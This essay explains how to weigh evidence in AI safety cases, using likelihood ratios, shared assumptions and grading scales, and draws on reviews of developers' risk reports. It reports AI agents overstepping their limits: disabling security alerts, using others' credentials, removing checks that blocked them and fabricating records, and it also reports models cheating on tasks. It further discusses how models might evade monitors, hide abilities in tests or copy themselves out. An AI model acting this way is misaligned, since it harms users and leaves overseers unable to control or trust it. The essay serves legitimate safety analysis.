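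The best support for an argument from analogy is a prediction that later comes true. In 1749, Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and its power to melt metals. Pointed metal attracted electricity, so he predicted that it would also attract lightning, and proposed an experiment. In 1752, experimenters in France followed his design and drew sparks from a pointed iron rod during a storm. Franklin did not know what connected the twelve properties, but the test supported his conclusion that lightning was electrical much more strongly than a thirteenth similarity would have.

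A successful prediction supports an analogy only if it would have been less likely without the analogy. The network that ran past the coin behaved as the comparison with evolution suggests. But anyone who noticed that the coin was always at the end of the level in training could have predicted this without thinking about evolution, so the result adds little support for the comparison.

Researchers could test a model organism more strictly by using it to rank five remedies and registering the ranking before developers try the same remedies on ordinary models. The two rankings should match if the model organism is a good guide, but would match exactly only once in 120 times if it is no guide. An exact match would therefore have a likelihood ratio of up to 120, or almost seven bits. Correctly predicting only the best remedy would have a ratio of at most 5.

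## Combining evidence of different kinds

Someone judging a coding agent may have clean tests, a proof about its sandbox, an audit of its internals and the good record of an earlier model. Each has its own likelihood ratio, and it is tempting to multiply them. For two pieces of evidence, E₁ and E₂, the rule that always holds is

P(E₁ and E₂ | C) / P(E₁ and E₂ | not C) = [P(E₁ | C) / P(E₁ | not C)] × [P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | not C and E₁)]

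The last ratio is the strength of E₂ for someone who already knows E₁. It equals the ratio for E₂ alone if E₁ gives no further information about E₂ once we know whether the claim is true. Statisticians call this conditional independence, and it must hold both when the claim is true and when it is false.

It may be valid to multiply two tests' likelihood ratios even if their results are correlated across all agents. For example, if most sound agents pass both tests and most faulty agents fail both, an agent that passes one is more likely to pass the other, but multiplying the ratios may still be valid. It stops being valid when faulty agents that pass the first test are more likely than other faulty agents to pass the second.

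### One assumption behind several results

Suppose a sound agent always gets a clean result, and a faulty one gets a clean result 10% of the time. Three conditionally independent clean results then have a combined likelihood ratio of 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000, which would raise the probability that the agent is sound from 50% to 99.9%.

Now suppose that all three methods rely on the same log of the agent's commands, and that there is a 5% chance that the log omits harmful commands. If it does, all three results are clean whatever the agent is like. The probability that a faulty agent gets three clean results is

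0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.1³ = 0.05095

A sound agent still gets them every time, so the combined ratio is 1/0.05095, or about 20. That raises the probability of soundness from 50% to only 95%, and the evidence amounts to about 4.3 bits instead of ten.

A fourth result from the same log would raise the ratio from 19.6 to 19.96, and further results could never raise it above 20. Checking the log is far more useful, because the same three results would have a ratio of 91 if the assessor became 99% sure that the log was complete.

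The calculation resembles the earlier one for models that behave well only in tests, but here an administrative mistake can make the evidence uninformative without the model doing anything clever. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes such a mistake. Anthropic's filters are supposed to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but for about eleven months, until April 2026, they did not run on contractors' chats. The lack of blocked requests in those chats was therefore no reason for reassurance, however many chats there were.

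### When a second line of argument helps

Engineers of safety-critical software call an argument with several separate lines of support "multi-legged". One leg might be a proof that a program meets its specification, and another a long statistical test of the running program. The proof is misleading if the specification is wrong, and the test is misleading if its inputs are unrepresentative or if the oracle (the device or person that decides whether each output is correct) makes mistakes.

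Robin Bloomfield and Bev Littlewood examined such arguments in a 2003 paper on how diversity affects confidence. Suppose one leg is a test and the other a proof, with a 10% chance that the test's assumptions fail and a 5% chance that the proof's do. If these failures are independent, the chance that both legs fail is only 0.5%. But if the testers judge outputs against the same specification the proof relies on, an error in it can undermine both legs. If such errors account for four of the proof's five percentage points of doubt, the chance that both legs fail is at least 4%, so the test removes little of the doubt left by the proof.

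In 2007, Littlewood and David Wright analysed an idealised case that adds a verification leg to a testing leg. In one plausible example, the second leg cut the remaining doubt to a third. They also found that a second leg could support the claim in every respect and still leave an assessor less confident than the first leg alone would. They took no position on whether this happens with real experts and systems.

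A small change to the earlier example shows how it can happen. Suppose the scorer sometimes raises false alarms, so a sound agent passes a suite of tests 60% of the time and a faulty one 10%. There is again a 5% chance that the scorer is broken and passes everything. The assessor starts with a 50% probability that the agent is sound.

| Suites passed, with no failures | Likelihood ratio for soundness | Probability that the agent is sound |
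|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 | 81% |
| 2 | 6.6 | 87% |
| 3 | 5.0 | 83% |
| 4 | 3.5 | 78% |

Any one of these passes would be good news by itself, but a working scorer should have raised a false alarm by now. The third pass therefore mainly suggests that the scorer is broken, the probability of which has risen from 5% to 33%. Showing the scorer a recording of a real deletion would test this. If the test shows that the scorer works, the three passes have a likelihood ratio of 0.6³/0.1³, or 216.

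### Varied evidence and its exceptions

Philosophers of science have long held that, other things being equal, varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly than evidence of one kind. One reason to believe this "variety-of-evidence thesis" is that different methods can detect different faults. Suppose a faulty agent is equally likely to be careless with files or careless with passwords. One test catches 90% of the file faults and no password faults, and another does the reverse. A faulty agent passes either test 55% of the time, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of only 1.8.

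Repeating the file test raises the ratio only to 2.0, because the test still misses password faults. But a faulty agent passes the two different tests only 10% of the time, because one of them is good at finding whichever fault it has. The combined ratio is therefore 10, whereas multiplying the separate ratios gives 3.3. Conditional independence fails here too, but this time multiplying understates the evidence.

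Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed in the early 2000s that the thesis has exceptions. In a simple version of their model, an instrument is either reliable and always right, or unreliable and random in its reports. Suppose a tool for detecting hidden aims has a 20% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable tool reports "no hidden aim" 20% of the time. Two such reports from the same tool give a likelihood ratio of 7.3 in favour of no hidden aim. One such report from each of two such tools gives a ratio of only 5.1.

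The single tool does better because two favourable reports are also evidence that it works. An unreliable tool would produce both only 4% of the time, and if the tool is reliable, both reports are right. With two tools, each report does less to show that the other tool works. This advantage no longer matters much when tools start with an 80% chance of being reliable. Two reports from one tool then have a likelihood ratio of about 100, compared with 440 for one report from each of two tools.

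The exception arises only if unreliable tools usually give unfavourable reports. Safety tests more often fail in the opposite way, finding nothing whatever the AI system does. In this model, two tools are always better than one if an unreliable tool gives a favourable report at least half the time. Similarly, François Claveau found in 2013 that the thesis holds again if unreliable sources are biased rather than random, though exceptions reappear when sources are only partly independent. For AI evaluations, a second method is therefore usually more useful than a second run of the first.

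### Chains and parallel lines

A chain of argument holds only if every step holds. If five steps each have a 90% chance of holding, independently of the others, the whole chain holds with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. If the steps aren't independent, the probability could be anywhere from 50%, if no two steps ever fail together, to 90%, if they all always fail together. When a step fails, the argument no longer supports its conclusion, though the conclusion may still be true.

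A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined a fragment of one, which argues that a model lacks the ability to cause unacceptable harm through hacking. The fragment is a chain of only seven components, but they calculated that 95% confidence in its conclusion would require about 99.3% confidence in each. Multiplying the probabilities and adding up the doubts gave nearly the same answer. They doubt that anyone could justify such confidence in judgements about future events, and suggest that several diverse arguments for a single claim might help.

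When several separate arguments support the same conclusion, only one needs to be sound. Suppose an argument has five steps, each with a 90% chance of holding, so that the whole argument has a 59% chance. Two such arguments that are independent give an 83% chance that at least one holds. If they share a step, the chance falls to 79%, and adding more arguments that rely on that step can't raise it above 90%. A diagram with many arrows leading to a conclusion can therefore mislead unless it shows where the arrows pass through the same step.

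### Results that someone has selected

A set of favourable results may also be weaker evidence than it looks because of how it was put together. In the counting example near the start, sound models passed a test 90% of the time and faulty ones 30% of the time, so each pass had a likelihood ratio of 3. Five independent passes would have a combined ratio of 3⁵, or 243.

But suppose the developer ran 20 such tests and planned to publish any five that the model passed. A sound model would almost certainly pass at least five, and a faulty one would do so 76% of the time. The announcement "our model passed these five tests" then has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3. If the developer also revealed that the model had failed the other 15, the results would be overwhelming evidence of a fault. Readers who know only about the five passes have to guess how many tests the developer ran.

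A team can select evidence without being dishonest. It may drop a test that gave an awkward result because the test seemed badly designed, but never look for flaws in the tests that went well. Navaie checked ten papers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Nine discussed their limitations in substance, but only one met his standard for complete reporting. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. These results are a rough indication because only one person classified the papers and there were only ten. The true share with complete reporting could be as high as 40%.

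Announcing the tests in advance, as OpenAI did with its forecasts for GPT-5.4, largely solves the problem. If a developer hasn't done that, a reader can still give it more credit for publishing unfavorable results. But it could disclose several embarrassing failures and still leave out the worst one.

### OpenAI's fixed tests, observation and audits

OpenAI measures alignment with fixed tests, observations of models in training and real work, and audits in which AI agents search for ways to make a model misbehave. It argues that these methods together provide stronger evidence than any one alone. Whether they do depends on how often the methods miss the same faults.

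Fixed tests give each new model the same tasks, so they can show that it is worse than its predecessor at, say, respecting an explicit refusal of access. Observation is a poor way to detect this, because a change in the number of incidents may only mean that people are using the new model for different work. But the company writes its fixed tests after identifying a kind of failure, so they are likely to miss new kinds.

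Observation can reveal failures that nobody would think to test for. In one case that OpenAI disclosed, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to cover monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts.

Audits are most useful for failures that are too rare to observe or too dangerous to wait for. An auditor who can change the environment could recreate the circumstances of the hypothetical deletion accident. If the auditor found the right combination, about 300 attempts would give a 95% chance of seeing the mistake, compared with 1.2 million ordinary sessions. OpenAI's auditors have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked them, and making up replacement records without telling the user.

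Audits can also reveal behaviour that safeguards hide. If a safeguard blocks an action in real use, observers can't see what the model would have done next. An auditor can find out by removing the safeguard in an artificial environment.

In fixed tests and most audits, a model may recognise that the environment is artificial. Observing real use avoids this weakness, so it is the most valuable addition to the other two methods. But every method needs some way to recognise misbehaviour, whether a scoring rule, a monitor or the auditor's judgement. Suppose an agent quietly leaves inconvenient results out of its summaries, and neither the rule, the monitor nor the auditor would flag this. All three methods would then give a clean result, however many tests or audits were run. People could instead check a sample of the work from scratch, without relying on the automated judgements.

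The methods also become less independent over time. When an audit exposes a gap in the fixed tests, OpenAI builds a new test to cover it. If developers then use that test to decide whether their correction has worked, a pass partly reflects that they kept working until the model passed. A new audit that looks for the same fault in other forms would provide more independent evidence.

### Anthropic's parallel lines of argument

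Anthropic says in its 2026 risk report that it will maintain parallel lines of argument that do not depend on realistic behavioural tests. Business Standard gives monitoring during deployment as an example. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, the tests will miss the fault, but monitors could catch it in real use. Tests could also reveal a fault in a model whose work nobody monitors. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* reports that the company acknowledged in a filing for its planned stock-market listing that its monitoring does not cover every deployment.

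Evidence presented under separate headings is not always independent. The February 2026 edition of Anthropic's report bases one claim on prior expectations and another on an assessment of the model's alignment, and a third claim is that the model cannot undermine that assessment. The last two claims form a chain, because the assessment is worth little if the model can undermine it. Prior expectations are a more independent line of evidence. They rest partly on experience with earlier models, so they could be wrong if a change in training gave only the newest model a fault. The assessment of the new model might then catch that fault.

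The August edition also contains both structures. It gives several parallel reasons to think that severe misalignment is not widespread in the company's models, including the record of similar models, and experiments in which deliberately misaligned models were easy to detect. Its argument that the company would prevent most harm is closer to a chain. It requires that a misaligned model make many attempts, that many of these happen where monitors can see them, that the monitors flag at least one, and that staff respond in time.

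Most of these arguments assume that the models lack strong covert capabilities, meaning they are not good at evading the checks on their behaviour. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi points out that Anthropic concedes many of its other claims would fail if this assumption were false. A model that could plan without revealing it in its written reasoning, and choose well when to act, might both pass the assessment and escape the monitors. If earlier models had the same ability, their clean record would also be in doubt.

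Anthropic's evidence for the assumption is that its models do poorly on tests of these skills. thezvi thinks the assumption is probably true for now, but objects that a model with covert abilities might hide them in those tests. He adds that evaluation awareness would undermine the alignment assessment much more if a model were dangerously misaligned. This affects the shared-assumption calculation, because the combined ratio is limited by the chance that the assumption fails if the claim is false. An assumption might be 95% likely to hold overall but only 70% likely to hold for a misaligned model. Three results with a ratio of 10 each would then have a combined ratio of 3.3, instead of the 20 or so that 95% would give.

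Anthropic's models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times during an evaluation, and broke into real systems in three incidents. thezvi stresses that the company did not notice until it carried out a large review prompted by events at OpenAI. This weakens any argument that Anthropic's monitoring would surely have caught any serious misbehaviour. However, the episode does not measure how well Anthropic monitors its own deployments, because the fault lay in an outside partner's test set-up.

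AI systems that check other AI systems could introduce another shared failure. IBTimes UK reports that, according to the same filing, AI systems assigned to assess other models have misbehaved. If the same model grades the alignment assessment and reads the deployment logs, one fault in it could make both checks miss a problem. Using different models for the two jobs would help, unless their training gave them the same fault.

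Dependence also matters when Anthropic estimates harm by multiplying the probability of misalignment by the share of harm its defences would fail to prevent. Suppose widespread, undetected misalignment has a 1% chance of existing and the defences normally stop 90% of harm. The estimate is then 1% times 10%, or 0.1%. But thezvi argues that misalignment that escaped detection would probably escape the defences too. If the defences stopped only 20% of the harm in that case, the estimate would be 0.8%. Anthropic makes some allowance for this, since it describes mitigation in such a case as only "somewhat likely".

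Finally, the August edition covers eight pathways to catastrophe, such as a model copying itself to outside computers or poisoning the training data of its successors. thezvi objects that defences against these eight are poor evidence of protection against others, because Anthropic had the eight in mind when it prepared its arguments. The company could ask outsiders to propose new pathways and check whether its existing defences would stop them. Even if the defences stopped all of ten independently proposed pathways, they could still miss up to about 26% of such pathways, at 95% confidence.

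## Grading a claim and deciding what the grade permits

The person who decides whether to release a model usually reads a grade, a short verdict such as "very low risk" or "weak support", instead of working through every test and audit behind a claim. A grade can mislead even if the graders weighed the evidence well, because it may have to express both how probable the claim is and how much evidence supports that probability.

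### Probability and weight

In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), Keynes called the amount of relevant evidence the weight of an argument. In his example, we know that one urn holds equal numbers of black and white balls, but we don't know the proportions in a second urn. The probability of drawing a white ball is one half for either urn, but that figure has more weight for the first.

Suppose one coding agent has deleted files without permission once in 1,000 sessions, and another has done so 100 times in 100,000. The best estimate for each is 1 in 1,000. But the 95% range for the first agent runs from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180, while the range for the second runs from about 1 in 1,230 to 1 in 820. Another 1,000 sessions with no unauthorized deletions would halve the estimate for the first agent and lower the estimate for the second by 1%. A manager who reads only "1 in 1,000" cannot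 tell which agent is worth testing further.

Keynes thought that relevant evidence always adds weight, even when it leaves us less sure of a claim. An assessor who learns that the scoring program missed some deletions knows more than before, although her confidence in the agent falls. Most practical scales instead grade the quality of the evidence, which can fall when someone finds a fault in it.

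### Scales from medicine and climate science

GRADE, a scale widely used in medicine, rates the certainty of a body of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Researchers began developing it in 2000. Randomised trials start at high and observational studies usually start at low. Assessors then take off a level or two for each serious problem: bias in how researchers ran the studies, conflicting results, too little data, signs that unfavourable studies went unpublished, or indirectness. Evidence is indirect if it concerns different patients, a different treatment or a different outcome from those in question.

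Two heart drugs of the 1980s, encainide and flecainide, show why indirectness matters. Doctors expected them to save lives because they suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, and irregular heartbeats predict sudden death. In a randomised trial that counted deaths, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo. More trials of the drugs' effect on heartbeat would not have revealed the extra deaths.

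Much of the evidence about AI models is indirect in the same way. Suppose a developer ran a large, well-controlled experiment on last year's agent, in artificial folders, and recorded whether it said it would ask before deleting anything. The evidence might start with a grade of high. An assessor could lower it one level because the claim is about a newer agent, and another because the experiment recorded what the agent said it would do rather than what it did. The evidence for the claim about the new agent would then be graded low, however many sessions the developer ran.

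The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) also considers whether different lines of evidence agree. Under its 2010 guidance, authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then use both ratings to choose a level of confidence from very low to very high. The claim that safety tests make models look better than they are would rate poorly on this scale, perhaps as "medium evidence, low agreement". There are several careful studies, but their results conflict. Six OpenAI models did worse in a test than in real use, while Claude Fable 5.2 cheated far less when told that it was in a benchmark. Even high agreement would be weaker support for a claim if all the studies relied on the same automated grader.

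The IPCC has separate words for probability, such as "very likely", which means at least 90%. Authors are generally supposed to use these terms only when the evidence is good enough. David Budescu and colleagues found in 2009 that people typically took "very likely" in the panel's reports to mean well below 90%, even with the definitions in front of them. Printing the number beside the word reduced the problem.

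### Belief and plausibility

Another way to show how much is unknown is to give two numbers instead of one. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends this for estimates of AI catastrophe. He imagines a six-sided die with three sides visible, one with a star and two blank. At least one side has a star, so the belief in rolling a star is 1/6. At most four sides have one, so the plausibility is 4/6. The difference, 3/6, is ignorance. Someone asked for a single probability might say 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star.

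The same method can be applied to the claim that a model has no hidden aim. Suppose one assessor assigns 60% to evidence for the claim, 5% to evidence against it and 35% to what she does not know. Her belief is 0.60 and her plausibility is 0.95. A colleague assigns 92% for, 8% against and nothing to ignorance, so his belief and plausibility are both 0.92. Lohn calculates a probability by dividing the share for the claim by the sum of the shares for and against. Both assessors get 92%, although she has much more reason to ask for another test.

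That formula can give odd results when little is known. One of Lohn's examples assigns 0.1% to evidence for a catastrophe, 0.3% to evidence against it and 99.6% to ignorance. His formula gives 25%, but splitting the ignorance evenly between the two sides would give almost 50%. The evidence hardly favours either figure, which is a good reason to report the ignorance itself.

Combining several people's figures is harder. Lohn takes two experts who are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe. If each counts the rest as evidence against a catastrophe, one standard rule puts both the combined belief and the combined plausibility at 4.2%. Another rule treats the conflict between the experts as ignorance, and gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%. If each expert instead assigns the rest to ignorance, both rules give a belief of 32% and a plausibility of 100%. Lohn acknowledges that this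 variation is an important shortcoming, and warns that belief and plausibility are not always lower and upper bounds on a probability. It therefore seems safer to report each assessor's belief and plausibility separately than to combine them.

### Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case that shows what grading involves in practice. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), they argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. They said a scheming model would need stealth equal to that of the most skilled people and at least basic situational awareness, meaning usable knowledge of its own circumstances. They tested for both abilities and concluded that Gemini did not have them to the necessary degree.

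If harm requires both abilities, an assessor only needs to show that the model lacks one. Suppose the assessor is 70% sure that the model lacks the stealth and, independently, 70% sure that it lacks the awareness. The chance that it lacks at least one is 1 − 0.3 × 0.3, or 91%. But *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* questions whether harm requires both. For example, a stealthy model might find what it needs to know about its situation in its instructions. If either ability could be enough, the model must lack both, and the chance of that is only 49%. The paper recommends that DeepMind argue that the model lacks both. It also rejects the argument that harm requires stealth, which was based on the comparison with human employees.

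The reviewers sorted the test results into five grades: strong confirmation, moderate confirmation, weak confirmation, mixed or neutral, and disconfirmation. Each grade expresses a likelihood ratio in words, so it does not measure how probable the claim is.

| Claim | Support from the evidence |
|---|---|
| The stealth tasks reflect the stealth that real scheming needs | Moderate |
| Gemini did worse than people on those tasks | Moderate |
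| Gemini lacks top human-level stealth | Weak |
| A model that fails the awareness tasks lacks basic situational awareness | Weak |
| Gemini fails the awareness tasks | Moderate |
| Gemini lacks sufficient situational awareness | Weak |

Two of the five stealth tests provided most of the support. One required the model to cover up what it had done, and the other required it to word forbidden content so that a monitor would miss it. A model with excellent stealth should have done better on both. A test of whether the model could sway people's decisions was weaker evidence about stealth, because the result also depends on how persuasive the model is and how hurried the people are.

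In nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness, the model had to notice that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. All eleven measured what the model did, so they could not distinguish a model that was unaware of its situation from one that was aware but did not act on it.

The same failures can support a narrow claim moderately and a broad claim weakly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model without top human-level stealth fails the tasks 95% of the time, while a model that could show such stealth on tasks of this kind fails 20% of the time. Failure then has a likelihood ratio of 4.75 in favour of the narrow claim, that the model lacks such stealth on tasks of this kind. A model that would be stealthy in deployment, perhaps only with tools and memory that the tests left out, might fail 60%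 of the time. The ratio for the broad claim, that the model would not be stealthy in deployment, is then only about 1.6.

The reviewers withheld figures like these because they considered the probabilities highly subjective and because the pieces of evidence overlapped. Their third reason, which seems the best, was that the main disagreements were about whether the tasks measured the right ability and whether the results would transfer to deployment. Adding up the scores more precisely would not have settled either question.

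The two people who did the grading found that it forced them to examine the evidence from different angles, but that the outputs "were not directly useful". This is easy to believe, because a developer cannot work out what to do from a column of "moderate" and "weak". A grade is most useful when the reasons are given with it. For example, a developer who learns that nine tests repeat one idea knows which tests to write next.

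### Rewriting the claim to fit the evidence

The top claim in DeepMind's diagram is that, in a given deployment, the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". Read literally, this covers every kind of harm from a misaligned model, including harm done openly, but the tests covered only certain skills useful for scheming. The reviewers could not tell whether the "AI model" included its tools and memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind or the whole of Google, with about 185,000 employees. The paper also doesn't define severe harm.

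The evidence gives moderate support to a claim such as "In DeepMind's 2025 tests, with the prompts and tools described in the paper, Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably hide its actions, evade a monitor or remove restrictions placed on it." This version names the model and the conditions, replaces "could not" with "did not reliably", and drops "even if it was misaligned", which the reviewers considered untestable.

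The rewritten claim is much less useful to someone deciding on deployment, who needs to know what will happen in the future. DeepMind could add a second claim, that scheming by this version will not cause named teams using it with listed tools a loss above a stated size before a stated date. The published tests support that claim only weakly, but its wording shows what would strengthen it, such as tests with the same tools and evidence that the monitors work. It also shows when the claim expires, because a new version or tool would require fresh evidence.

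The reviewers judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision, although they could not establish whether DeepMind had used it to make one or meant it as research. As research, the case is very valuable because it states its argument clearly enough for other people to find the gaps.

### The dispute over numerical confidence

Some safety engineers want to calculate a numerical confidence for the top claim from figures for each part of the argument. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined twelve proposals for doing this, several of which used belief and plausibility. They showed that every method could give implausible results when they made small changes to the proposers' own examples. They also found little evidence that any method worked in practice, since the proposers had mostly offered one example in which the answer looked reasonable.

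Suppose an argument covers ten hazards, with 99% confidence that engineers have dealt with each of nine and no evidence about the tenth. Averaging the figures gives 89%, which hides that nobody has looked at one hazard. Multiplying them avoids this, but the result then depends on how finely the argument is divided. An engineer who writes 99% in every box gets 90% for a diagram with ten boxes and 61% for one with fifty, even if the second diagram sets out the same argument in more detail.

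Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, accept much of this criticism but still see a use for numbers. They want engineers to check first that the argument is logically sound and that they have answered every known defeater (a reason for doubt that would overturn a step if it held). Engineers should estimate probabilities only after that, partly to find where more evidence would help most. The unexamined hazard would make the argument fail the first check, so no average could hide it. Their approach does not solve the problem of the fifty boxes, or show that an engineer who writes 99% is right 99% of the time.

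Leaving out numbers has drawbacks too. Two managers can agree that a risk is "low" when one means 1 in 10 and the other 1 in 10,000, and they may never discover the difference. A reasonable compromise is to use numbers to find out which assumptions matter, and to publish them as ranges with the assumptions stated. A rule such as "release at 95%" would rely on the numbers more than anyone has yet shown to be justified.

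### METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report

In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 acting on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". METR, the organisation that measures time horizons, reviewed the argument as first received and again after Anthropic revised it. METR (2026) recommends the first review, but the overall conclusions are the same in both. The second, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), rates each claim separately on the information provided, the reasoning and METR's own agreement. For the claims below, the information was sufficient wherever METR rated it, but the ratings for reasoning and agreement varied.

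| Anthropic's claim | Reasoning | METR's view of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Its current training is relatively unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent goals | Sufficient | Agree |
| Its alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Sufficient | Agree |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| Limits on its hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult | Significant issues | Agree |
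| The overall risk is very low but not negligible | Significant issues | Agree |

The last two rows show why separate ratings are useful. METR thought that the claims were true but that Anthropic had not argued for them well enough, and a single grade would have hidden one of these judgements.

METR's main doubt was whether the alignment assessment would have caught a problem. It expected the model to recognise that many of the scenarios were artificial, and Anthropic had not studied in depth how this affected the model's behaviour. While measuring Opus 4.6's time horizon, METR also found 19 runs in which the model cheated, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5, though it had not checked the two models in the same way. METR did not regard cheating as a strong sign of a dangerous goal, but thought that other misbehaviour might have escaped notice.

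METR's second major doubt concerned the evidence that the model's abilities were limited. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. Three had first said that this was likely and two that it was already possible, but all five changed their answers after someone followed up with them. METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them, and wanted tests that could show the model failing at particular long tasks.

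A developer's correction can make a model look less dangerous while casting doubt on the developer's other evidence. Opus 4.6 had scored well on a test of completing a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR privately that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. METR became slightly less worried about the model's stealth, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

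METR also said that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That record is good evidence against an open and frequent fault. It is much weaker evidence against the possibility that the model would act only on a rare opportunity inside an AI company, since such a model would probably also have caused no major incident in those weeks.

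Anthropic could have vetoed the review. METR reports that it reworded only one minor issue because of Anthropic's check before publication, and that the removed information did not matter to its main conclusions. The veto still creates a selection problem, because readers would probably not have seen a review that Anthropic blocked.

### From "very low" to "low"

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from the company's summer 2025 models as "very low, but not fully negligible". The wording hardly changed for Opus 4.6, although it was a more capable model. In June 2026, Anthropic corrected the summary of its system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which had given the alignment risk as "low" where the body said "very low". Anyone who had read only the summary would have thought the rating had risen.

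In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported no new concerning alignment properties. thezvi's *Claude Opus 5* quotes the risk rating as "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview". The risk had therefore risen within the "very low" category before it crossed into the next one.

In August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low" and cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A blog post on the same document, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), reports that the rating for automated AI research stayed at "low", but that the company was less confident in it because its best task-based tests had become too easy to distinguish between models.

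Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also combines verbal grades. It calls severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has detected "very unlikely" and gives four reasons, two that each make it "unlikely" and two that each make it "somewhat unlikely". Suppose that, starting from even odds, each "unlikely" reason alone would lower the chance to 20% and each "somewhat unlikely" reason to 35%. If the four reasons are independent, together they lower it to about 2%. If they all rest on the same evidence, the chance stays near 20%. The step from "unlikely" to "very unlikely" therefore depends on how much the reasons overlap, which the grades alone do not show.

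METR has since reviewed the August rating. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's report. thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarises METR as doubting the method but agreeing that the risk is low. In the spring, METR was able to ask the company more than two dozen questions, so its agreement in October adds less independent evidence than its agreement in March. Anthropic again had the right to veto publication. Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms for future reviews.

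### How much evidence a decision needs

These grades alone don't determine whether to release a model. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that how sure we need to be before accepting a hypothesis depends on how serious a mistake would be. In his example, a manufacturer can reasonably accept that a batch of belt buckles has no defects on much less evidence than it would need to accept that a drug contains no lethal amount of a poison. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

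For a simple decision, we can calculate how probable a claim must be to justify acting on it. Let G be the gain from acting if the claim is true, L the loss from acting if it is false, and p the probability that it is true. Acting is better than doing nothing if p × G > (1 − p) × L, or equivalently if p > L/(G + L).

Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that a coding agent with full access deletes files without permission in no more than 1 in 100,000 sessions. Given the gaps in the evidence, she considers anything from 85% to 99% defensible. The company has two options, with invented costs:

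| Option | Gain if the claim is true | Loss if it is false | Probability required | Expected result at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial with 200 volunteers whose files are backed up | $5,000 | $20,000 | 80% | Gain of $3,750 |
| Release to all customers | $10 million | $500 million | 98% | Loss of $15.5 million |

The trial is worth running anywhere in the assessor's range. The release is not worth it at 95% but would be at 99%, so more evidence could change that decision.

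The trial could supply that evidence. Suppose the volunteers run 10,000 sessions without a deletion. The chance of that result is 90% if the claim is true and the rate is 1 in 100,000, but 14% if the claim is false and the rate is 1 in 5,000. The likelihood ratio is about 6.7, which raises the probability that the claim is true from 95% to 99.2%, enough for release. But if the rate when the claim is false is 1 in 40,000, the ratio is less than 1.2 and the probability rises only to 95.7%. The company would then need to run a longer trial or reduce the loss from a failure. Automatic backups for every customer might cut that loss from $500 million to $50 million, which would lower the probability required for release to 83%.

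Changing the decision in this way is often easier than finding more evidence. The reviewers of the Gemini case judged how critical the decision was by how severe the possible harm was, how many people and systems were exposed to it, and how easily someone could control it. Weak support for the claim that Gemini lacks dangerous stealth might be enough to let a few researchers use it on an isolated machine, but it would be far too little to let the model change the code behind Google Search without close review. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, note that aviation requires massively more evidence and rigour than everyday reliability does.

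For the worst harms, the formula can require a higher probability than the available evidence can justify. If the loss is a million times the gain, p must exceed 99.9999%. Clean test results cannot establish such a high probability for a general-purpose model, so a developer would have to wait or limit what the model can affect.

### Whether stakes should affect belief

One can object that the harm a mistake would do has no bearing on whether a claim is true. An agent does not become more likely to delete files because the files are valuable. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey made a version of this objection in 1956, arguing that scientists should report probabilities and let others decide how to act on them, since the same hypothesis may guide many decisions with different stakes.

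The objection is right that the stakes should not affect the probability itself. If the assessor reports 90% instead of 95% because she is worried about a wide release, and a manager then sets a high threshold for the same reason, they have counted the stakes twice. Her lower figure would also block a medium-sized trial that requires 92%, even though the evidence justified the trial. In the calculation above, the stakes changed the probability required and the value of further testing, but not the assessor's 95%.

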